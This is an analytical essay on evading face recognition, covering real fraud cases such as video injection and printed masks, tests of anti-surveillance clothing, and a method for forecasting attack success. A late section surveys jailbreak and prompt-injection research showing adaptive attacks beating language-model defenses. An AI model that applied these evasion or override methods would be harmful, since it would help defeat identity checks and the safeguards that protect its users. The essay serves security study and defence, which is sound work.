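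The mask results suggest a deliberate response, though mainly to travelers and customers with covered faces rather than to people trying to hide. CV Dazzle is a case of replacement. Harvey's account gives no sign that anyone adopted neural networks to defeat the makeup, and their greater accuracy is enough to explain the change. Improvement and replacement can't be fully separated in this case, because better detectors had no effect on a camera until somebody installed them.

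How long a disguise lasts depends on whether developers respond to it deliberately and how quickly face recognition improves in general. Keeping a design secret may prevent a deliberate response, since developers cannot train on something they have never seen, but it does not prevent general improvement. A well-known design is vulnerable to both. Neither affects a shop that never updates its cameras, so a pattern from 2010 might still work there.

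## What has happened outside the laboratory

In January 2021 the Chinese company RealAI unlocked phones using glasses printed with a pattern computed from a photograph of each phone's owner. Kang (2021) reports in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that RealAI tried 20 phones and opened all 19 Android models within 15 minutes, but not the iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from low-end models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in another person's name.

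This demonstration covered far more phones than the study of 3D-printed face pieces, which tested two. But the figures are RealAI's own, and Kang doesn't say how many attempts failed. Some of the phones may also have been easy to fool. Elcomsoft found that a printed photograph can unlock certain Android phones, so a thief wouldn't need special glasses for those. The iPhone measures depth and uses infrared light, which probably explains why a flat printed pattern failed against it.

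The security company IOActive (2025) tested phones that rely on a single selfie camera and calculated a spoof acceptance rate for each one so that it could compare products.

Face ID did fail in a simpler demonstration two years earlier. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes how researchers from the Chinese company Tencent unlocked a phone by putting altered glasses on its owner. The researchers used no computed pattern. They had to defeat only the liveness check because the owner's real face was in front of the phone, so a thief who had only the phone could not use this method.

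In 2020, testers at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, tried to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another specific person. MITRE lists the test in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS record, reports that the testers succeeded with a pattern computed using a substitute model. The physical attack therefore transferred from the substitute model to a commercial product, which few published tests have shown. However, the testers had a valid account with the service, and the record gives neither a success rate nor the number of people involved.

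### What fraudsters have used instead

ATLAS labels each case an exercise or an incident, and the physical test is an exercise. The catalog's best-documented fraud against a face check is an incident in Shanghai, where two people surnamed Wu and Zhou deceived a government tax system from 2018 onward. Prosecutors had charged them by January 2021.

According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal information and sharp photographs on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to the tax system in place of its live camera feed. With the stolen identities, a shell company could issue fake tax invoices to its clients.

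This attack, known as video injection, isn't physical evasion, since nobody changed what was in front of a camera. A depth sensor or an infrared filter would have made no difference because the camera was off. To stop it, the operator has to verify that the video comes from the phone's camera, which is a different problem from recognizing a fake face.

MITRE writes that the two people "fraudulently collect[ed]" $77 million, but the newspaper gives 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the value of the fake invoices. A seller of fake invoices earns what clients pay for them, which may be a small part of their face value. The cost of entry was apparently low. Splaitor's *China's Facial Recognition System*, a weaker source, cites the Xinhua Daily Telegraph as reporting that a stolen identity cost 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38).

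Criminals can now buy tools for this kind of fraud. MITRE records that in October 2024 security researchers found someone selling a product called ProKYC that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The same year, testers at iProov, a company that sells face verification, passed a mobile identity check by injecting face-swapped video into it. Mitchell (2025) notes in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that they did this in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in publicizing the threat, but the Shanghai case shows that criminals had used a similar method years earlier.

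Some frauds succeed mainly by deceiving the customer. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing resident who lost 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings to a newly opened account. The scammers then emptied it, although the bank was supposed to verify the transfer by face recognition.

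Physical evasion has also happened outside demonstrations. In Wenzhou, China, local government employees clocked in absent colleagues by holding up printed masks of their faces, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). Ordinary surveillance cameras recorded them. The employees did not need to know anything about the recognition model, and the attendance system evidently had no effective check for a live face.

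| Case | Who did it | Deception | Computed physical pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax system, from 2018 | Criminals | Stolen photographs made into injected video | No |
| Face ID, 2019 | Researchers | Altered glasses on the owner's face | No |
| Face identification service, 2020 | MITRE's testers | Physical pattern | Yes |
| 19 Android phones, 2021 | RealAI | Printed glasses | Yes |
| Mobile identity check, 2024 | iProov's testers | Injected face-swap video | No |
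| ProKYC, 2024 | Criminal sellers | Fake documents and selfie video | No |
| Wenzhou attendance system, 2025 | Employees | Printed masks of colleagues | No |

In these seven cases, only researchers and testers used a computed physical pattern.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), who include researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this pattern holds across machine learning. Most attacks in the research literature use the gradient to work out what to change, but the paper argues that actual attackers get by with simpler methods.

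The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by a computed attack of this kind. They also looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that people have known for decades.

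In a case recorded by MITRE, some attackers altered brand logos by hand on fake web pages. The model that compares a page's appearance with real brands missed the imitation, but other parts of the detection system still flagged the pages. A bank's selfie check can also combine several checks in this way.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers prefer simple methods because they choose whatever takes the least money and effort to reach a goal. They complain that researchers measure these badly, usually by counting queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any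 cost in money, and none counted people's work.

The frauds in Shanghai and Wenzhou fit the argument well and, unlike the evidence on phishing and spam, they show how people attack face recognition. Both groups wanted to impersonate particular people and had a cheap way to do it. The best explanation for the lack of computed disguises in impersonation is therefore that attackers have not needed them.

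Another explanation is that attackers cannot easily carry out these attacks. Grosse et al. (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes access to information that attackers seldom have. The survey also found that all six kinds of attack it considered could apply to systems in use, so lack of access makes these attacks harder but not impossible.

Computed attacks may also occur without anyone noticing. The phishing study is weak evidence against this, because it examined pages about which the detector was uncertain and would have missed a page designed to make the detector confidently wrong. Similarly, a phone unlocked by a thief in patterned glasses would record a normal unlock, and its owner might blame a stolen passcode. If 100 such thefts took place and each had an independent 1% chance of leading to a public report that identified the method, the chance of seeing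 no reports would be about 37%.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write of real attackers' use of gradients that "we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could recognize a computed attack afterward. Later papers sometimes repeat the original finding without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites the finding when it states that no concrete evidence exists of a real intruder using gradients, but the finding still rests on the 2022 search.

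The slogan also leaves out attackers who buy a pattern that somebody else computed. RealAI warned that its attack would become much easier if a hacker published the algorithm, and ProKYC shows that criminals will pay for a finished tool. Under a broad definition, attackers also include people who already wear computed patterns, bought from clothing companies, to protect their privacy.

### Clothes and glasses for sale

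Reflectacles, an American brand, has sold glasses meant to defeat face recognition since 2015, and its page *Ghost* lists one pair at $208. The range of products has since grown. 張 (2026), in *穿在身上的防火墙*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, gives prices from 35 euros for a T-shirt by the Berlin company Urban Privacy to about $780 for a knitted dress by the Italian brand Cap_able. Sales may still be modest. Yelo Pomelo, a seller on the craft marketplace Etsy, told the Mozilla Foundation that it had made 3,400 sales in six years, not all of them of products for confusing cameras.

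*‘Adversarial clothing’* (Hill, 2026), a Guardian report from July 2026, describes British designers who expect privacy to become a fashion trend as face recognition spreads through public spaces. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, thinks one celebrity at a prominent event could make adversarial clothing popular. Experts in the report caution that how well it works depends on the surveillance system and the conditions.

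Many of these products target something other than face recognition. Cap_able's computed patterns are meant to make an object detector label the wearer as an animal instead of a person. A face recognition system looks for faces, and a patterned sweater leaves the face uncovered. Urban Privacy prints dozens of faces on its clothes to confuse the software, but a system that looks for every face in an image will usually find the wearer's too, so the extra faces may add processing without hiding anyone.

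For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, the reviewer set up a home security camera to send an alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it with and without each product. The camera missed her in every garment tested from Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, but the same garments failed against a program that finds people by their body pose. The test never compared her face with a collection of stored faces, so it did not measure whether the garments prevent face recognition.

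*Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reports a test of an infrared-reflecting lens coating sold by Zenni, an online glasses store. The coating blacked out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs and prevented Face ID from unlocking an iPhone. 404 Media expects that face recognition would still match the wearer in an ordinary photograph taken in daylight.

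| Product | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garments from two sellers | Person detector in a home camera | No alert |
| The same garments | Program that detects body pose | Wearer detected |
| Reflectacles glasses | Person detector in a home camera | Wearer detected |
| Reflectacles glasses | Face ID and a Windows face login | Owners not recognized |
| Zenni coated glasses | Face ID | Phone did not unlock |
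| Zenni coated glasses | Infrared camera | Eyes blacked out |

Both tests were independent of the sellers, which makes them more valuable than advertisements. But they were small, reported no repeated trials, and did not include a comparison with equally loud clothing that lacks a special design. They tested face recognition only on the owners' own devices. The devices' failures to recognize their owners show that the glasses disrupted a one-to-one check made with infrared light at close range, but are poor evidence of what would happen in a watchlist search using color video.

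Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, which sells recognition software, said its system worked despite Cap_able's clothing. The claim is plausible because the clothes leave the face uncovered, but NtechLab had as much reason to make it as Cap_able had to claim the opposite.

### Will the next update break it?

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that these products are mostly "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has seriously tested the products, so buyers have no reason to trust them, and that even a product that passed a test could fail against the next version of the software.

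Some disguises keep working after software updates, although the fashion researcher Jennifer Bell, according to 張, believes that every update makes the designs obsolete. In the experiment by Petrelli and colleagues, printed snoods lost much of their effect against newer software, while goggles kept theirs. A coating that reflects infrared light should also survive many updates, because it changes the light reaching the sensor, though it has no effect on cameras that ignore infrared.

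Even if only Schneier's weaker claim is true, buying one of these designs is a gamble, because the buyer cannot tell when it has stopped working. 張 also quotes Nilofar Mireshghallah, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that one clear frame is enough for the system to identify someone. A person who would otherwise have stayed away from a protest could be worse off with a hoodie she wrongly trusts than with no hoodie.

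The sellers also defend the garments as a way to draw attention to surveillance, which doesn't depend on fooling a camera. Rachele Didero, who founded Cap_able, says in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that the garments are meant "to make a problem visible and to provoke a reaction". Tidball likewise values them as a public statement that encourages debate. Even Bell, who doubts that they work, sees them as a visible sign of resistance. Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* cites a poll in which about 60% of respondents saw face recognition as another step toward making Britain a surveillance society, so the message has a potential audience.

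This is a sound defense of the clothing as protest, since a garment can prompt debate about surveillance even if every camera recognizes the person wearing it. But it does not excuse an untested technical claim. Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that "disrupt facial recognition" and calls the shirts a statement of refusal on the same page. If the pattern fails, a customer who wants only the statement loses nothing, but one who is hiding from a stalker may be in danger. The two purposes also conflict, because clothes that draw attention to a cause make the wearer more noticeable.

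### The cheapest route, and what nobody reports

Attackers may not need a computed disguise. Impersonators have often used a stolen photograph, a prepared video or a phone call instead, and ordinary clothing may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid recognition. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that the most effective gear may already be in people's closets. But covering one's face can draw police attention. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who covered his face to avoid a scan. Officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

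Defenses change which attack is easiest. The Shanghai fraudsters animated their photographs because the tax system required a moving face. If banks and governments learn to reject injected video, some fraudsters may turn to masks or printed glasses, and the lack of such cases so far would be a poor guide to how many will follow.

The present record is also incomplete. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse et al. combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and had only 32 security incidents across all kinds of AI. Published reports often left out details of the company and the application that investigators would need to understand the attackers' motives. Banks, and especially the criminals who beat their face checks, have reason to keep these attacks quiet.

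Attackers' failures are just as hard to count. News outlets seldom report that a phone rejected a thief's mask, and clothing sellers have little reason to publish tests in which their products failed. London's police have made more than a thousand arrests using live face recognition, according to 張, but it is impossible to tell from that total how many wanted people walked past the cameras unrecognized, or how many of those arrested had tried to disguise themselves.

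## Forecasting the balance for a given system

Someone choosing a phone or running a border gate needs a forecast for one system, which no published success rate supplies directly. A forecaster can get from the published evidence to an estimate in six steps:

1. Name the system and the attacker's goal.
2. Establish who commits first and how often each side can update.
3. Discount laboratory success for physical loss and transfer.
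4. Estimate how long the attack or the defense will last.
5. Compare the attack with the cheapest alternative.
6. State a probability, a date and a test that would settle the question.

### Naming the contest and the order of moves

The name in step 1 has to specify the product, its threshold, the number of tries and what counts as success. "Face unlock" is too broad because phones differ widely in how easily they are fooled. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the consumer group Which? opened 133 of 208 phones with a printed photograph of the owner, while phones that measure depth were much harder to trick. People who skip this step tend to count every published attack as evidence against face recognition in general, even if ten of the papers tested only FaceNet. They may also treat dodging, which means avoiding being recognized, as evidence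 that a thief could pass as a phone's owner, though it is poor evidence of that.

In step 2, the forecaster lists what each side must decide in advance and how soon it can change those decisions. A phone maker chooses the sensors for the life of the phone but can change the software later. A thief can adjust a disguise between attempts, and a passer-by can adjust one between walks.

The operator of a face recognition system can have the last move, even though attackers have it in most papers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a company able to get around one version of a photo-altering tool can ignore every picture posted after that version. They add that a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognize that person at 30. Archived street video gives an operator the same advantage.

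### Discounting and dating the evidence

Step 3 turns a laboratory result into a rough chance of success per try:

chance per try ≈ L × f × t

L is the success rate on the model the attack was designed for, f is the share of that success that remains after printing, wearing and filming, and t is the share that remains when the attack is used on an unfamiliar model. If L is 90%, f is 50% and t is 25%, the attack's chance of success, L × f × t, is about 11%. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, about a quarter of the computed pattern's effect remained when people wore it as paint.

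Forecasters can easily discount the same result twice. If researchers tested worn objects against a finished product they had no access to, their success rate already includes both losses, so f and t are both 1. The opposite error is to use the maker's false acceptance rate for random strangers. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* calls that rate insufficient for judging targeted attacks.

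In step 4, optimism about defenses needs checking first. Later analysis found more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against altered images ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That count leaves out defenses that survived the same scrutiny, so it is not a failure rate.

Old attacks can also keep working long after a defense is available. Depth sensors that stop printed photographs have been on sale for years, yet photographs opened 53% of the phones that Which? tested in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar Dutch test, in which a photograph opened 92 of 133 phones still on sale, or 69%, up from 43% three years earlier. The mix of phones tested varies from year to year, which may partly explain these changes. Individual manufacturers can still fix the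 problem quickly. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test, which the S25 series had failed.

### Comparing alternatives and committing to a test

Step 5 helps the forecaster avoid mistaking the most ingenious attack for the main risk. If a photograph can unlock a phone, the success rate of computed glasses hardly matters to the phone's owner. The forecaster should also check what the attacker gains. According to Speight, most British banking apps refuse the weaker kinds of face unlock and ask for a fingerprint or PIN, so a thief who unlocks the phone can read messages but may not be able to move money.

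Many assessors only describe a system as "vulnerable", a claim that no result could contradict. A forecast in step 6 needs a number, a date and a result that would count against it, all specified before anyone runs the test. A lack of news reports can't test the forecast, because successful evasion often goes unnoticed.

### A stolen phone

The three forecasts below run to December 31, 2027. Inputs marked as illustrative are guesses chosen to show the method, so the resulting percentages are no more reliable than those guesses.

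Suppose a thief steals a phone that measures depth and infrared light, and tries to unlock it with something worn on the face. The thief can design the attack around defenses the maker has already chosen, but has only five tries. An iPhone also requires the passcode when nobody has unlocked it for more than 48 hours, so a thief who starts preparing after the theft has about two days.

The best starting figure is 49%, the rate at which 3D-printed face pieces got past two phones and two access control systems (39 of 80 pairings of attacker and target). The researchers tested worn pieces on finished products, so the figure needs no discount for physical loss or transfer. It does need discounts for skill, because experts made the pieces, and for age, because the devices date from 2023 or earlier. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of matching the experts' work in time, and 30% of the effect survives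 on a phone sold in 2027 (both numbers are illustrative). The forecast success rate is then 0.49 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 3%.

The forecast ranges from 0.7% to 7% as the thief's skill varies from 5% to 50%, and from 1% to 10% as the surviving effect varies from 10% to 100%. The kind of phone matters more than either. On a model picked at random from the Which? tests, a photograph works 64% of the time, so a thief who can find a suitable picture half the time (an illustrative figure) has a 32% chance of unlocking the phone. Even on the phone with depth sensing, a thief with a 10% chance of having seen the owner enter the passcode (also illustrative) is more likely to get in with the passcode than with a disguise.

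A laboratory could test the forecast by giving 200 people without special training two days and five tries each on a current phone. If the forecast of 3% is right, about six should get in, and the chance of 13 or more getting in is less than 1%.

### A staffed border gate

Suppose an impostor carrying someone else's passport approaches an automated gate while an officer watches. The gate's operator had to choose its defenses before the impostor chose a disguise, but the impostor cannot practice on the gate and risks arrest on the first failure. If, for illustration, the software accepts the disguise 30% of the time and the officer independently overlooks it 40% of the time, the impostor gets through 12% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the disguises that disrupt software most are likely to look strangest to a person.

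If the software's acceptance rate ranged from 10% to 50%, the forecast would range from 4% to 20%. If the share of disguises the officer overlooked ranged from 5% to 100% (an unwatched gate), the forecast would range from 1.5% to 30%. The officer's attention therefore affects the forecast most, but attack papers seldom measure it.

The simplest alternative may be to wear no disguise. An impostor who happens to resemble the passport's owner might pass the software 10% of the time and the officer 90% of the time, which gives a 9% chance of passing both. On these numbers, the disguise adds only three percentage points. A border agency could test the 12% forecast for the disguise with 100 unannounced trials. It should expect about 12 successes, and more than 20 would be strong evidence against the forecast.

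### A street watchlist

Ana, who is on a watchlist, walks past a live police camera in a disguise. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software missed undisguised recruits in roughly 7% to 16% of passages, so 10% is a reasonable baseline. Suppose the disguise also defeats the software in 20% of the passages in which it would otherwise have recognized her (illustrative). She then goes unrecognized 28% of the time:

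0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

The disguise accounts for only 18 of those 28 points. An ordinary face mask might work as well against some of the software that NIST tested in 2020.

If the disguise's effect ranged from 5% to 50%, the forecast would range from about 15% to 55%. The number of cameras can matter more. If three cameras fail independently, Ana's chance of passing them all drops to about 2%. If all three fail on the same people, it stays at 28%. Her chance of remaining unidentified also falls, to about 15%, if the police later search the recording from one camera with software that cuts the disguise's effect to 5%.

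To test this forecast, an operator could put 200 volunteers on a watchlist and have each walk past the camera once with the disguise and once without, with the software at its usual threshold. The software should miss about 56 volunteers with the disguise and 20 without. If the forecast is right, the number missed in disguise would be below 40 or above 72 only about 1% of the time.

| Attacker and system | Forecast for one encounter | Input that changes it most | Effect of that input |
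|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, phone with depth sensing | 3% | Kind of phone | 32% for a phone picked from the Which? tests |
| Impostor, staffed border gate | 12% | Officer's attention | 1.5% to 30% |
| Ana, street watchlist | 28% at one camera | Number of independent cameras | 2% at three cameras |

### Traffic signs and pedestrians

Few studies test finished face recognition products, so tests of other AI systems are a useful check on discounts this heavy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide road signs from cameras and tested them on four recent car models from leading brands, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original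 papers' own transfer tests. About an eighth of the published success rate remained, compared with a quarter for face paint.

The published rates also ranked the attacks incorrectly. An attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with 18.9% worked every time on one car's stop-sign recognition. The 28 failures out of 30 are hard to dismiss, even though the tests took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons and three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works only sometimes.

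Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment of the approach, while an attacker trying to make the car detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. When this memory was taken into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. Like the attacker hiding a sign, Ana must succeed at every moment if a street system raises an alert on a single match.

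However, memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks tried on it, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only a potential factor.

Researchers have tested attacks on traffic-sign recognition in several cars, but research on pedestrian detectors has not yet reached that stage. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested printed patterns on eight research detectors, which look for people in an image without identifying them. On image files, the patterns cut average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 100% to below 45% in every case.

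Volunteers then wore a pattern in front of a camera, and the researchers again report high success rates. They ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, but the distances were only 0.5 to 1.5 meters. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers 1.5 meters in about a tenth of a second, so these trials provide almost no evidence about whether a car would detect a pedestrian in time to brake. They are more relevant to a camera beside a door. The study did not include a commercial system.

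### Language models

Defenses for language models have fared much worse than the cars did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers or to stop instructions hidden in a document from hijacking the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defenses that let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. Human attackers did even better than software, succeeding in every scenario of a contest with over 500 participants.

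Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their result is therefore another reason to distrust a defense that only its designers have tested, but it doesn't justify expecting attacks to succeed 90% of the time at a border gate.

| | Face at a camera | Road sign | Language model |
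|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually commits first | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Attempts | Few, and in person | One altered sign meets every passing car | Often thousands, from anywhere |
| Feedback to the attacker | Immediate on a phone, little on a street | Little without the same car | A reply to every query |
| Loss between design and input | Often large | Often large | None, because text arrives exactly as written |

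Even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed at least once in thousands of queries. When attempts take little effort, defenders also find it hard to recover. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defender cannot stay ahead when new attacks take far less effort than new defenses. It cites a phrase that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

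One prediction is that attackers will keep winning until designers rebuild the systems with security in mind, instead of patching each attack. Depth sensors offer some support for this view, because they stop the whole class of attacks that present a printed photograph.

### What researchers have reason to publish

A forecaster depends on published research, which may favor attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. One of these reviews, on ways of resisting face recognition, cites 48 papers on attacks and 13 on defenses. In the 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, attacks outnumbered defenses by an average of 2.15 to 1.

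Zhang attributes the gap to the different standards for attack and defense papers. An attack only has to break one version of one model, perhaps under favorable conditions, but reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and attacks without making the system slower or less accurate. A university laboratory can also demonstrate an attack with ordinary equipment, while some defenses require a manufacturer to redesign its hardware. Companies have little reason to publish the defenses they build.

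These reasons are plausible, but the overall count depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of black-box attacks contributes 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one on certified robustness contributes 19 and 162. Across all 16 reviews, counting duplicates, there are about 1.4 attack papers for every defense paper. That ratio falls to 1.1 without the black-box review and rises to 1.9 without the certified robustness review. The figures for face recognition are unsurprising, since that review is about evasion.

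One objection is that researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang replies that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. Zhang does accept that in some areas good defenses may exist but seldom reach products. This fits the phone market, where most models that Which? tested still accept a photograph in place of a face.

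Forecasters should therefore give almost no weight to the number of attack papers. Favorable test conditions matter more, but step 3 already corrects for them. A forecaster who then lowers the estimate again because "the literature is biased" corrects for the same problem twice.

### What a more robust model would cost

Defenders might hope that larger models will solve the problem without new sensors or guards. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated what that would take on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures used in the RobustBench ranking. They trained classifiers of many sizes to resist tiny changes to an image, then fitted a formula to the results:

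loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Loss measures how badly the classifier does, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are values fitted to the experiments. Enlarging the model and its training set shrinks the first two terms but not E, so returns diminish and eventually stop. B and E depend on the quality of the computer-generated pictures used in training.

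The study's best model classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly. The formula predicts that accuracy will rise slowly with more computing and level off near 90%. People also level off near 90%, because roughly one attack in ten alters the picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. The 74% model took a little over 10^21 operations. Even if the price of computing halved every two years (an illustrative rate), it would take more than 50 years for the larger job to cost as little as the smaller one did.

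That estimate extends the formula far beyond the experiments behind it and assumes the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation and concluded that further progress depends more on better methods than on scale. The formula is also limited to tiny changes to every pixel. It doesn't cover worn objects such as the printed snoods of Petrelli and colleagues, which lost much of their effect against newer models. The formula gives reason to doubt that scale alone will stop computed attacks, but a defender can still gain from better training data or a depth sensor.

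### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are making attacks easier to develop. In March 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of real defenses against altered images, working from the published papers and code. In *Claudini* (2026), agents outperformed more than 30 earlier methods of attacking language models, mostly by recombining them.

Automated defense is also advancing. *CoDeL* (September 2026) describes a defense for AI agents, trained against attacks that evolve alongside it. On one test, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against this defense and 18.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the best alternative tested. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reports that a defense that revises itself after failures withstood adaptive attacks better than handcrafted defenses did.

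Both results probably overstate how secure these defenses are. Meta-SecAlign is one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, and the agents in *Claudini*, which had full access to the model, beat its largest version every time. So a test in which it lets through only 18.9% of attacks is not very severe. *DARWIN* (2026) retested two earlier defenses that had also evolved against automated attackers, and a newer automated attacker beat them more than 92% of the time.

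*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make more targets worth attacking, since an attacker can run many attempts at once and let most of them fail. It cites earlier work predicting that attackers will benefit more than defenders. Bono adds that defenders can attack their own systems to find flaws, but must then fix each flaw safely, without breaking compatibility or interrupting service. A phone maker that retrains its phones' software to reject masks must make sure the software still accepts their owners.

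The argument from cheap attempts is weaker for disguises, because somebody still has to make and wear each one. Suppose a disguise costs $900 to design and $100 to print and fit. An agent that cuts the design cost by 90% reduces the total from $1,000 to $190. Even if design were free, each disguise would still cost $100, and the thief would still have only five tries. Fraudsters who feed false video into a bank's app have no such minimum. Automation is therefore likely to change the cheapest alternative in step 5 sooner than the success rate of masks in step 3, so a forecast for a bank's remote face check will go out of date faster than one for a staffed gate.

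Defenders can use the same tools before they release a product, and *Claudini* proposes automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defense. A phone maker could run thousands of simulated disguises against its software every night. It would still need to test real disguises on people to learn which of the simulated failures also occur with a physical sensor.
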